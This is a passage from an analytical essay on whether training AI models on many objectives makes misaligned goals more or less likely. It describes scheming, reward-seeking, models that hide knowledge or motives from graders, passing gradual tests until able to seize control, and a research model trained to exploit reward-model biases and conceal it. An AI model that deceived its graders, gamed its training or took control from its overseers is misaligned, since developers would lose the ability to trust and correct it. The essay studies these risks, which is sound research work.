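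Another commenter suggested a possible mechanism, in which the brain rewards us when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about us. That reward could extend to online admirers, because the brain represents their pleasure in much the same way. It might also extend to flattering chatbots, which would separate it from status as we normally understand it. The same mechanism wouldn't work for inclusive fitness, because we get no similar signal of how well our genes are spreading.

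### The sperm-donation reply

Gwern Branwen, who made the sperm-donation reply to Sotala, also stresses that people can see what selection would favour. If sperm banks stayed open for enough millennia, men would evolve a longing to donate. Men who understand this could donate now, without that longing, but hardly any do.

Donating is inexpensive. A commenter in the thread estimates that each donation costs about $125 and has about a 10 percent chance of leading to pregnancy, which works out to about $1,250 per pregnancy. Most of that is shipping, which the recipient often pays.

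Limits on donation make the gain smaller than it first appears. According to BioEdge (2025), Germany limits clinic donors to 15 children each, and the United Kingdom limits them to 10 families. The United States has guidelines but no legal limit. But 15 children is still more than seven times as many as two.

Donating sperm can also give a man many children only because few men want to donate. Suppose a country's clinics arrange 10,000 births a year. If 100 men donate, each fathers 100 children a year. If a million men donate, each can expect one child every hundred years.

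Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks when humans evolved. This explains why men have no urge to donate, but not why men who know that donating would spread their genes still don't care, unless that was never their goal. Gwern and Sotala may both be right, because people could have kept desires for sex, children and status without acquiring the goal of spreading their genes.

Whether that is reassuring depends on what developers want. Suppose they train a model to be honest, helpful and careful. If they want exactly those traits, a model that kept all three, as people kept their drives, would be a success. But if the traits are only signs of what they want, such as concern for people's welfare, the model could keep all three and still lack what they want.

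A model may also keep a goal and still act against it when its goals conflict. A model with ten goals, one of them honesty, might still lie whenever the other nine outweighed it. Soares points out in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. He argues that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

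The human record therefore gives some reason to expect a model trained for several things to keep recognisable versions of them. This counts against the size version of the argument, on which the divergence would be very large. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that an AI keeps the right goals but gives them too little weight.

### Reward as the strength of an update

Sotala thinks fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. In a comment on Sotala's post, the AI researcher Quintin Pope made the parallel claim that reward measures how strongly training changes a model, and is not the target of training.

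Pope's example is REINFORCE, a simple method of reinforcement learning. Each time the model acts, the method changes the model's parameters by

learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

The learning rate is a number that the developer chooses, and it sets the general size of the steps. Reward appears in the formula as another multiplier. (Strictly, the multiplier is the total reward that follows the action, and newer methods are more complicated.)

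Suppose a model has one parameter, *θ*, and turns right with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*θ*</sup>). With *θ* at 0, it turns right half the time. When it does, the last term in the formula is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises *θ* by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the chance of turning right next time is about 51.2 percent. A reward of 2 raises *θ* by 0.1, and the chance becomes about 52.5 percent. Doubling the learning rate instead of the reward would have the same effect.

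Now suppose the reward has two parts, with one scorer giving 1 and another giving 0.5. The model turns right and *θ* rises by 0.075, as it would if a single scorer had given 1.5. In this method, the number of objectives affects an update only through the total reward. It matters only because different scorers lead training to strengthen different behaviour.

Pope concludes that we should predict what a model will do from the behaviour that training strengthened, not from a supposed "true goal" of the process. In one experiment, a simulated mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. It was doing what it had done throughout training, although this looks like a failure if the goal was cheese.

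Other experiments suggest that reward matters less than one might think. In offline reinforcement learning, a model learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour rather than from its own attempts. Pope cites a finding that such models often learned to behave well and safely even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. The recorded behaviour must have supplied much of what they learned. The finding is weaker evidence about a language model that generates its own attempts, because rewards then help determine which attempts it makes later.

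On this view, adding objectives can make a model more predictable by training it in more kinds of situations. For example, developers who reward a coding model only for honest reports on finished work have to guess how it will report failed work and work it never started. If they also reward honest reports in those two cases, they can extrapolate from its behaviour in all three.

It is hard to describe what training strengthened. Before the cheese moved, "goes to the upper right" and "goes to the cheese" both accurately described the mouse's behaviour. If the mouse had followed the cheese to a new place, we could have called that consistent with its training too. A commenter in the thread wondered what it would mean for Pope's approach to make a false prediction. To make predictions that could turn out false, the approach needs a way to choose between descriptions in advance.

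Gwern objects to this kind of argument for another reason. Even if reward only scales the updates in a simple learning method, that doesn't settle what a model that can plan will pursue. Such a model might think about what its grader wants and then do it. If the result scores well, the update strengthens that thinking as well as the action, so training also strengthens aiming for reward.

### Were modern humans trained on something else?

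In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope gives a further reason to doubt that the human case tells us about AI. Pope argues that modern people have genes similar to those of ancestral humans, but their brains learn from different experiences, so they are not simply ancestral humans moved to a new environment. The comparison in AI would be two models with the same design, one trained on old data and the other from scratch on new data, and it would not be surprising if they behaved differently.

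Pope roughly estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, at two per second, while natural selection makes one small change to the species' genes. Those updates depend on each person's experiences and on reward circuits that make some experiences feel good and others bad. Natural selection does not directly control the updates, whatever it favours.

If Pope is right, contraception is a poor example of a distribution shift, and premise 3 of the natural selection argument loses its main support. But some shifts happen within one lifetime. Adults who grew up before sucralose was on sale could enjoy it the first time they tasted it because they already liked sweetness, even though it didn't give them the energy that sugar had. Pope can answer that people go on learning as adults, but these adults liked sweetness before they ever tasted sucralose.

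Pope's distinction weakens the size version of the argument more than the persistence version. We can't tell how much of the difference between ancestral and modern behaviour comes from old drives in a new setting and how much from a different upbringing. Only the effect of old drives in a new setting resembles what would happen to a finished AI model under new conditions.

### Breeding for several traits

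Developers also choose their training criteria, whereas no one chose the criteria for natural selection. Critics often compare training to dog breeding for this reason, and dogs are a fairly encouraging case. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong response of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Most of the breeds that attack people unprompted are ones that breeders selected for aggression.

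Breeders can also favour traits that would be useless in the wild, such as being small enough to fit in a teacup. Advocates of the comparison think this kind of control gives developers an advantage even over parents. Parents can't change what a child's brain rewards, which may include cruelty or cheating, but developers can rewrite a reward that favours cheating or add a penalty.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar comparison earlier, in a response to *AGI Ruin*. He imagined breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He thought they would quite likely stay that way across the range of things that humans now do. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the breeding programme, he thought these traits might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's. His conclusion is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's, but it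 still includes a breakdown.

The philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book gives a longer list of differences. Developers try to produce models that behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas natural selection involved no attempt to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments. Developers can test a model in many settings, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can reward or penalise particular actions and, to a limited extent, look inside the model to see what it is doing. They can also train against a desire for power, which natural selection often rewarded.

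Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think that training, which adjusts the network itself, is more like a human upbringing than like evolution. Someone raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. They also point out that language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because OpenAI noticed problems in the versions it released and corrected them in later ones.

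All this helps most with problems that somebody notices. Breeders got the flat faces they wanted in bulldogs and pugs, but the dogs also had trouble breathing. A member of MIRI's staff, writing in a personal capacity, gives tigers as another example. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for being hard to see among leaves did not favour green over orange. If developers' tests have a similar blind spot, a model could be very different from what they intended and still pass.

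Barnett and colleagues would say that developers can correct such a problem once it appears, as OpenAI did. Gillen replies to MacAskill that the book's conclusion depends on problems that appear only late. The differences MacAskill points out are real, but most of them concern the whole process of developing an AI, and they have to be effective against those late problems too.

### The test that breeders never run

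The breeding comparison also leaves out how much power an AI might gain. Nobody has seen how a friendly dog would behave if it had the power to run a country. A very capable AI might go from answering questions to having many ways of getting what it wants without people's approval. This would be a distribution shift in which nearly all the new options were absent from training.

Gradual tests might not reveal it. Suppose a ruler wants to know whether a general would seize power if given the whole army. The ruler hands over one battalion, then a second, and the general stays loyal each time. A disloyal general would also obey at this stage, because one or two battalions aren't enough to win. The ruler could instead stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but a clever general might recognise that it was fake.

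Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be a sharp line between an AI that can't resist control and one that can't be stopped. They observe that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, where developers can notice problems and correct them.

How much we can learn from the middle range depends on how patient the model is. A model that badly wants something may try to get it too early, as an impatient general might rebel with three battalions and lose, and that would be a useful warning. A patient model would give no such warning, and adding criteria wouldn't help as long as every test took place while people were still in control.

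### Independent tests and shared flaws

More criteria can still rule out more wrong goals. Suppose 1,000 wrong goals would lead a model to pass a first test, and three more tests are added, each of which rules out four-fifths of the remaining wrong goals. That would leave 200 wrong goals after the second test, 40 after the third, and 8 after the fourth. If one right goal passed every test, and training were equally likely to produce any goal that passes, the chance of getting the right one would rise from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 9.

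These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how to count the goals a model might learn. They also depend on the tests' errors being independent, so that a goal that wrongly passes one test is no more likely to wrongly pass the next. If all the tests share the first one's flaw, all 1,000 goals that got past the first test also get past the others.

In an intermediate case, all the tests share a flaw that lets 100 of the 1,000 wrong goals pass, and the tests' errors on the other 900 are independent.

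| | After one test | After four tests | After seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1,000 | 8 | Probably none |
| 100 goals exploit a shared flaw | 1,000 | About 107 | About 100 |
| Every goal exploits a shared flaw | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the first few extra tests remove nearly all the goals that such tests can remove. After that, finding one test without the shared flaw would help more than adding a hundred that have it.

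The same is true of the tiger's prey. Deer, gazelles and antelopes all have the same trouble telling orange from green, so a tiger that had to hide from all three would be under no more pressure to stop being orange than one that had to hide only from deer. A single kind of prey with human colour vision could add that pressure.

Developers can make the same mistake. Suppose they train three reward models on ratings from the same group of people, who tend to prefer confident answers. A model that sounds certain when it is wrong may score well on all three. A program that checks calculations is a better addition because, although it may have errors of its own, a confident tone doesn't affect its result.

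Some shared flaws are harder to avoid. If every test takes place while people can switch the model off, Gao's squiggle-maker can pass them all. A model whose goal is high scores can pass any set of tests it understands. Even very different tests may therefore err independently about flattery or coding mistakes but share an error about what the model would do if nobody could stop it.

### Would one goal be better?

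Sotala's hope for AI, by contrast, depends on training for one explicit goal from the start. On this view, a single objective helps, and adding more would make AI training more like human evolution.

A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* doubts that anyone could train for a single goal in the way Sotala means, because selection can't distinguish a goal from anything else that produces the same results. Selecting for fitness means favouring hunger, lust and other drives. Likewise, a developer who rewards only "human values" will get whatever most simply matches them on the training examples.

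The arithmetic about wrong goals and Sotala's suggestion are easier to reconcile if we separate how many goals developers want a model to have from how many ways they test for them. Suppose developers want accurate translations. They could have a bilingual reader check each one, ask a second reader to answer questions using only the translation, and compare technical terms with a dictionary. These are three criteria for one goal. If the checks have different flaws, together they catch mistakes that any one of them alone would miss.

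If the developers also reward translations that make the original author sound more impressive, they add a second goal. This could make the model less accurate, and it doesn't correct the flaws in the other checks. So even if Sotala is right that a single goal is better, it could still be better to test for that goal in several independent ways.

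## Does a plural training objective strengthen the argument?

Testing for one goal in several ways works only if developers have one goal in mind. A company may want its AI model to write working code, hold pleasant conversations, refuse dangerous requests and answer medical questions correctly, and it may grade each of these differently. This arguably strengthens the natural selection argument. Humans didn't internalise inclusive fitness even though it was a single target, and a model that learns from a dozen graders may have no clear target to internalise.

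Taken literally, this claim is false, because the company can add up the grades and a model could aim for the total. But that model would be pursuing its score, not what the company wanted the score to measure. A better version of the claim is that no goal the company would be happy with fits all the grades.

A model could still satisfy several graders in at least two ways. It could acquire a separate motive for each grader, or the single goal of getting high grades.

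### How training selects motives

Mallen and Shlegeris set out a general way to compare such outcomes in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025).

1. A "cognitive pattern" is any computation in the network that affects what the model does. For example, one pattern might make a coding model print 7 whenever a test expects 7.
2. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it.
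3. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to the patterns behind high-scoring actions.
4. To predict which patterns a finished model will have, we should therefore ask what each pattern would make the model do in training, and how much those actions would add to the pattern's own influence later, when people use the model.

In this scheme, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the model expects to lead to a certain result. The result can be any step in a causal chain. When a coding model does well, its code passes tests and gets a high score from a reward model, which leads to a high reward. The high reward gives the motive behind the code more influence in the finished model, and that influence has further effects in the world. A motive aimed at any of these results can lead to a high reward.

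Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which marks a wrong answer as correct. The reward model gives up to 5 points, including 2 for sounding confident.

| The model's motive | Tests passed | Reward model's points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code and admit its limits | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Pass the tests | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Pass the tests and impress the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Get a high reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
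| Gain power later, by scoring well now | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The last three motives tie for the highest reward: a mixture of motives, reward-seeking for its own sake, and *scheming*, which means performing well in training as a means to some long-term goal. The motive the developers intended earns the least because the grading is flawed. If they corrected the test and stopped giving points for confidence, all five motives would earn 13, so the reward still wouldn't favour the intended one.

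How much reward a motive leads to can also depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model's motive is to get a high number in the file where the developers record its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing the tests, it gets as much reward as a reward-seeker. If it learns to edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, the editing doesn't lead training to strengthen the motive.

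The highest-scoring motive isn't always the most likely one after training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the reward to evidence, which has to be combined with how likely each motive was beforehand. Suppose a model has learned so much from human writing that honest coding starts out 80 times as likely as reward-seeking. If the 3 extra points for reward-seeking multiply its odds against honest coding by 20, honest coding is still four times as likely. Many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

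### A motive for each grader

If a model has a mixture of motives, each one only has to fit its own part of training. The model might learn to make tests pass when it writes code and to keep people happy when it talks to them. Some motives can be very narrow, such as a motive to close every bracket.

Problems can arise when two of a model's motives conflict for the first time. Suppose a user discussing code with the model wants to keep a feature that makes a test fail. The model removes the feature if its motive to pass tests is stronger than its motive to please the user, and keeps it otherwise. If no training task had both a test and a user with an opinion, the model would have received the same reward whichever motive was stronger, so training would not have set the balance between them.

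Developers could include such conflicts in training, and the reward would then favour one way of settling them. But the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of motives. Three motives form 3 pairs and twelve form 66, and the right balance within a pair may vary with the situation. This problem can also arise with a single objective, which can produce many motives, as Sotala and Gao expect of AlphaGo, but a plural objective probably makes it worse.

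Some mixtures would be dangerous because they would lead a model to take power when it could. Others would produce behaviour much like that seen in training, which is how Mallen and Shlegeris describe models today. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* also predicts that models will learn behaviour suited to the situations they met in training, as dogs adapted to the environments people made for them.

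Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), is more pessimistic. A drive to help people would raise a model's reward early in training, but so would drives to understand parts of the world, to finish certain tasks faster, and to do things that people would find incomprehensible. Cotra sees nothing in the training data that would determine which of these drives grows into the model's later ambitions. Cotra thinks a powerful model would probably satisfy any mixture of them better without humans in control. That seems right for a drive to understand the world, since more computers and more freedom would help, but wrong for a habit of closing brackets. So the argument needs at least one drive in the mixture to concern much more than the task at hand.

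Training also might not produce a very fragmented mixture of motives. When developers add a new kind of task, the model has no motive that fits it, but a model that knows how graders work can do well immediately by aiming for a high score, and training then strengthens that aim. Language models similarly learn general patterns of language and don't just memorise texts, although a comment below the essay notes that larger models also memorise more of their training text.

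If developers grade an AI in only a few ways, one motive for each may be enough. The more ways they use, the more likely it therefore seems that the AI will have a general goal rather than a mixture of motives.

### What varied tasks have in common

Cotra's essay describes a hypothetical company that trains one model on mathematics, games, software, business advice and many other tasks. People grade most of the model's work, sometimes with the help of automatic scores. Cotra deliberately assumes that the company makes only basic efforts at safety.

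Graders make mistakes, and a model that knows more than they do can use those mistakes to score better. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, and the model had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored better by hiding this. Cotra calls the general strategy "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its graders, and knowingly ignores what they intended whenever doing so would raise its score.

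More careful graders, or tests that punish lying, would change which behaviour scores best, but a model that plays the training game would adjust. Straightforward honesty can never score higher than this strategy, and it scores the same only if training contains no case where the model could tell that dishonesty would score higher.

All of this could happen with a single grader, but variety matters because a fixed habit can exploit one grader's fixed mistake. If the only flaw is a weakness for confident answers, a habit of sounding confident is enough. Suppose another grader prefers modest answers, and a third doesn't care about tone but believes a false theory of the economy. No single habit works on all three, but a model can still exploit them by trying to find out what each one likes.

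Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion from the rule of thumb that models are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. More varied tasks break many accidental correlations. If keys are scarce in every training game, an agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake, and games with plenty of keys could correct that. But a high recorded score is correlated with high reward in every game because the developers built the training process that way, and this would be true even if they had graded everything perfectly.

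Varied tasks share more than the grading process. Many of them require resources, so Ngo and colleagues worry that training could also reinforce a goal of acquiring resources. Following instructions is another common element, and a more welcome one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect, since a model could learn to follow instructions with narrow exceptions for the few cases where disobedience is rewarded.

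Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) gives another reason to expect one general goal. A pattern that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than one that applies only to chess or only to code. This favours both reward-seeking and scheming over a mixture. But a schemer must also think of a high score as only a means to something else. If that thought never changes what the model does in training, it may fade, just as Carlsmith's altruist might come to love stacking bricks for its own sake.

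Even "getting high grades" can mean several things, which Redwood Research groups together as *fitness-seeking*. A model might pursue any of the following:

- The reward for the whole task.
- The reward that follows its current action, which is what determines how strongly training reinforces that action. If a task has three steps and gives rewards of 4, 0 and 6, the total is 10 but only 6 of it comes from the second step onwards (ignoring any discount for delay). A model that cares only about its current action has no reason, at the second step, to protect the 4 points it already has.
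- Being the model that people end up using, whatever its score.

When a model gets one reward at the end of a task, as most language models do, the first two goals lead to the same behaviour. The third could lead to different behaviour in an "honest test", where developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward accepts, even though it knows the developers will then retrain it, while a model that wants people to use it declines. So the lack of a clean target affects even this outcome, because the grades don't determine which part of the grading process a model will pursue.

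Reward-seeking also fits the natural selection argument poorly. A model that pursues reward for its own sake has internalised its outer objective, which the argument concludes models probably won't do. The human equivalent would be a man who donates to a sperm bank because he cares about spreading his genes. Such a model could still be dangerous, because what developers score isn't quite what they want. But that is nearly the opposite of the reason evolution suggests, which is that the model fails to internalise its objective. A mixture of motives fits the human case much better, and so does scheming, since a schemer pursues the score only as a means to something else.

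### Is one goal shorter than many?

The idea that variety favours a single goal is often put in terms of simplicity, which can be measured by the length of a description in bits. As an invented example, suppose each criterion takes 20 bits to describe and "whatever is graded" takes 100.

| Number of criteria | Bits for a list of the criteria | Bits for "whatever is graded" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 100 |
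| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |

The list is shorter for up to four criteria, and the two are equally long at five. With six or more, "whatever is graded" is shorter, and the gap grows by 20 bits with each new criterion.

The number of criteria matters less than how different they are, because the turning point comes later when they overlap. Working code and valid proofs, for example, both involve correctness. If the shared part takes 40 bits and each criterion adds only 5 more, the list doesn't reach 100 bits until there are twelve criteria.

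The example also assumes that training favours goals with short descriptions. The bias towards simple functions that Simplicia mentions gives this some support, and Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English".

But a network may need a lot of machinery to pursue a goal that is short to describe. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the simplicity of a goal from the simplicity of everything the network uses to pursue it. A reward-seeker has to work out what each grader rewards. If that adds 15 bits per grader, reward-seeking takes 100 + 15*n* bits and the list takes 20*n*, where *n* is the number of graders. The list is then shorter if there are fewer than twenty graders.

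Training may also favour speed over brevity. That would favour mixtures, because a model acting from habit doesn't have to guess what a grader wants. It would count most against schemers, which also have to reason from a distant goal to the need for a good score.

The order in which a model tries strategies may matter more than either. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine what it finally learns. If early habits already earn 95 points out of 100, reward-seeking can add at most 5, so training puts little pressure on the model to replace them, even if reward-seeking has a shorter description. Likewise, a model caught cheating early on may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have earned reward.

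*Physics of RL* (March 2026) argues for the same conclusion without relying on short descriptions. Its mathematical model divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score. Each improves with use, and practice on one task carries over to similar tasks.

Variety could matter because reasoning about graders may transfer between tasks better than habits do. Suppose practice on a task adds 1 unit of skill on that task for either approach, and practice on each other task adds 0.2 units for reasoning about graders but none for habits. With one task, both approaches gain 1 unit. With eleven tasks, reasoning about graders gains 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 units on each task, while habits still gain 1.

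*Physics of RL* is less one-sided because it also allows for habits that carry over between tasks. Training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely if reward-seeking gives an advantage in skill on average and carries over at least as well as habits do. With enough different tasks, it can prevail over habits even if the model hardly ever reasoned about reward at the start of training.

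The result depends on some assumptions that *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic. One is that when a model gets better at a task without thinking about the reward, the improvement doesn't carry over to when it does think about the reward. A commenter below the essay adds that the equations don't account for how hard a skill is to learn. If reasoning about graders works only when the model can already do the task, it may not be worth learning separately. The commenter also points out that arithmetic is useful in many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Variety in training may therefore favour general abilities as a class, of which reward-seeking is only one.

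### A written description as the target

Developers can try to supply the common target themselves. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that Anthropic trains its models on documents about those models and that OpenAI explicitly teaches its models a written specification. A model that knows such a document well could acquire the goal of acting as the document describes. Because the document covers everything the model does, including code and conversation, it might unify the criteria as effectively as the grading process does.

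In the example with bits, suppose "act as the document describes" takes 60 bits. It is then shorter than "whatever is graded" and any list of more than three criteria. But it gets longer if the grades contradict the document and each contradiction needs a 20-bit exception. One exception brings the total to 80 bits, and two bring it to 100, the same as "whatever is graded". With three, pursuing the grades is simpler again.

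Developers can reduce the number of contradictions by correcting the grades or changing the instructions. In *inoculation prompting*, they change the instructions during training to match what the grades reward. If they tell a model to make the tests pass even where the tests are wrong, a model that does so is following instructions.

Training can also change how a model interprets a written target while the model keeps trying to follow it. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a well-meaning model that loses reward because it won't write a faulty test's expected answer into its code. Training might lead it to believe that the developers want answers written in, rather than make it care less about what they want. Such a model would stop if someone convinced it otherwise, while a reward-seeker would continue wherever cheating still earned reward. A document therefore gives a model a better target than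 the grades, but the grades still affect how the model interprets the document.

### Mixtures that include good values

Another reply is that a mixture of motives may include the ones developers wanted. Ngo and colleagues accept that good goals might, with luck, restrain bad ones even in unfamiliar situations, but they worry about small errors in the good goals. Suppose a model has two goals, making money and being honest, but its concept of honesty differs slightly from ours, so that it wrongly approves one dishonest plan in a thousand. If it considers ten dishonest plans, it will probably approve none of them, but if it considers a million, it will approve about a thousand. It will then choose the most profitable plan from these and its honest ones.

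A good motive may be enough for a model that considers few plans, but not for one that searches widely for ways around it. The motive also has to outweigh the model's other motives, as Soares warned in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.

Human values are also plural, and that doesn't seem to make most people dangerous. *Where I'm at with AI risk* asks why an AI wouldn't learn "constrained, complex, human-like goals", given that training would presumably impose a huge penalty for killing everyone. It gives the example of the writer's own goals, which include the constraint of not murdering anyone to achieve them.

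Cotra considers a similar argument, that psychopaths may be rare among AI models because they are rare among humans, and replies that people under the near-total control of a group with different values wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel. That is true, but the reply assumes that the model's values differ from ours in ways that matter, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Human values do show that having many motives isn't a defect in itself, but not that training would produce the particular constraints most people have, or make them strong enough.

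### How dangerous is reward-seeking?

People who expect reward-seeking can also reply that it is better than scheming. This accepts that training may produce the wrong goal, and disputes only how much harm would follow. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) gives three reasons for thinking that reward-seekers are safer:

- They are often cheap to satisfy. A developer can give a model a high score at almost no cost, but can't give a schemer control of the world's resources.
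- They are selfish in a useful way. If one copy of a model monitors another, it gains by reporting the other's bad behaviour, because only its own score matters to it.
- They are easier to notice. A model that cares only about the current task has no reason to wait patiently for a better opportunity.

The last advantage could disappear if developers keep retraining models whenever they notice a problem. A model that fails an honest test might learn to distrust such offers. Training could also replace it with a model whose main goal is to remain in use, and that model would hide its motives for as long as necessary. Redwood Research thinks that competition between companies could push developers towards this kind of retraining.

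A reward-seeker that never rebels could also do harm through poor work. If developers ask it to check whether the next model is safe, it will try to produce a report that scores well. If nobody can easily tell a sound report from a merely convincing one, the developers may become more confident in the next model without it being any safer. Outsiders might also bribe the reward-seeker, since it takes so little to satisfy.

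Its goal might also change. "Get a high reward" gives little guidance when nobody is giving rewards, and a model that reflects on this might adopt a more ambitious goal. A copy that did so could pass the new goal to others through shared notes or memory. Even a model whose only goal was still a high score might eventually find that the surest way to keep it high was to take control away from the people who set it.

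## What do trained models learn from one objective and from many?

If grading a model in many ways pushes it towards reward-seeking, models trained on many criteria should respond more to their graders' preferences than models trained on one. If many criteria instead rule out wrong goals, those models should have goals closer to what their developers intended. Researchers have tested models trained on anything from one clean reward to the varied tasks used for a commercial language model, and their results provide evidence about both predictions.

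### One clean reward

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Formally, this is a single, simple, constant objective. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

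Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and got over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right, which was apparently easier.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was in a random place, the agent got it in 59.13 percent of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because a player crossing a level often runs into the coin anyway. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and it sometimes ran straight past coins.

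Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a single reward, but the two parts of the agent learned different proxies for the coin. One part, the "actor", chose moves, and the other, the "critic", estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, away from the spot the critic rated highest.

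Another game rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth having. When the researchers instead gave them twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

In a third game, agents were trained to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. It's hard to call this a mistake, because "reach the yellow line" doesn't settle whether the colour or the shape matters, even though it's about as simple as an objective can be.

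When 2 percent of the training levels in CoinRun had the coin in a random place, agents ignored it much less often in the test, and a higher percentage helped more. The reward was the same in every run, so the improvement came from more varied levels rather than additional objectives.

A small difference in reward apparently made a large difference to what the agents pursued. Suppose an agent that always runs to the end gets the coin in every ordinary level and in 59 percent of the random ones, as in the 2023 replication. If 2 percent of levels are random, it misses the coin, and therefore the reward, in 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8 percent, of all levels.

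A little variety in training isn't always enough to change what an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But in the maze where a simulated mouse learned to go to the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and the mouse kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. This was probably because going to the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, so the habit did little harm.

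These results establish the possibility version of the argument for a single objective. They also count against the hope that a constant, simple objective will reliably produce a matching goal. But the agents were small networks that knew nothing about coins or players before training, which put them in much the same position as the squirrels. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a language model that can already represent what its developers want.

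### Two goals, one after the other

A model can also have more than one objective because its objective changes during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects in mazes, where each object had a colour and a shape. Twelve agents each spent 3 million steps learning to find one object, such as a red cross. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents to find a second object for another 3 million steps, producing 96 more agents.

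To test the agents, they put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

Training had never asked the agents to choose between two goals, but their choices turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young described each agent's preferences by giving every object a score, with

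chance of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

For example, if a red cross scores 2, a black ring 1 and a blue diamond 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73 percent of the time and the cross over the diamond 88 percent of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

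After training on the second goal, agents still favoured features of the first object that the second one lacked. Agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more kinds of object. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red and taught it less about the new shape. Swapping the order of the two goals could therefore considerably change an agent's final preferences.

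This resembles the mixture of goals that Sotala sees in humans. It also supports the persistence version of the argument, since preferences from the first stage persisted after a change in what earned reward.

However, the agents with two goals also had twice as much training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a second goal. A fairer comparison would use the eight agents that trained on the same object in both stages. The experiment also can't show what happens when goals conflict, because no agent had both goals at once.

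### Many criteria with a common source

Reward models can have many unrelated flaws. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such flaws and to hide that it was doing so, and four teams then investigated it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues applied a similar procedure to Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download.

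The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferences for recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and answers that end by recommending films. One of the 52 was a bias against admitting such flaws, which the researchers later used to teach the model secrecy. They trained the model to exploit 46 of the other 51 and held back 5 for testing.

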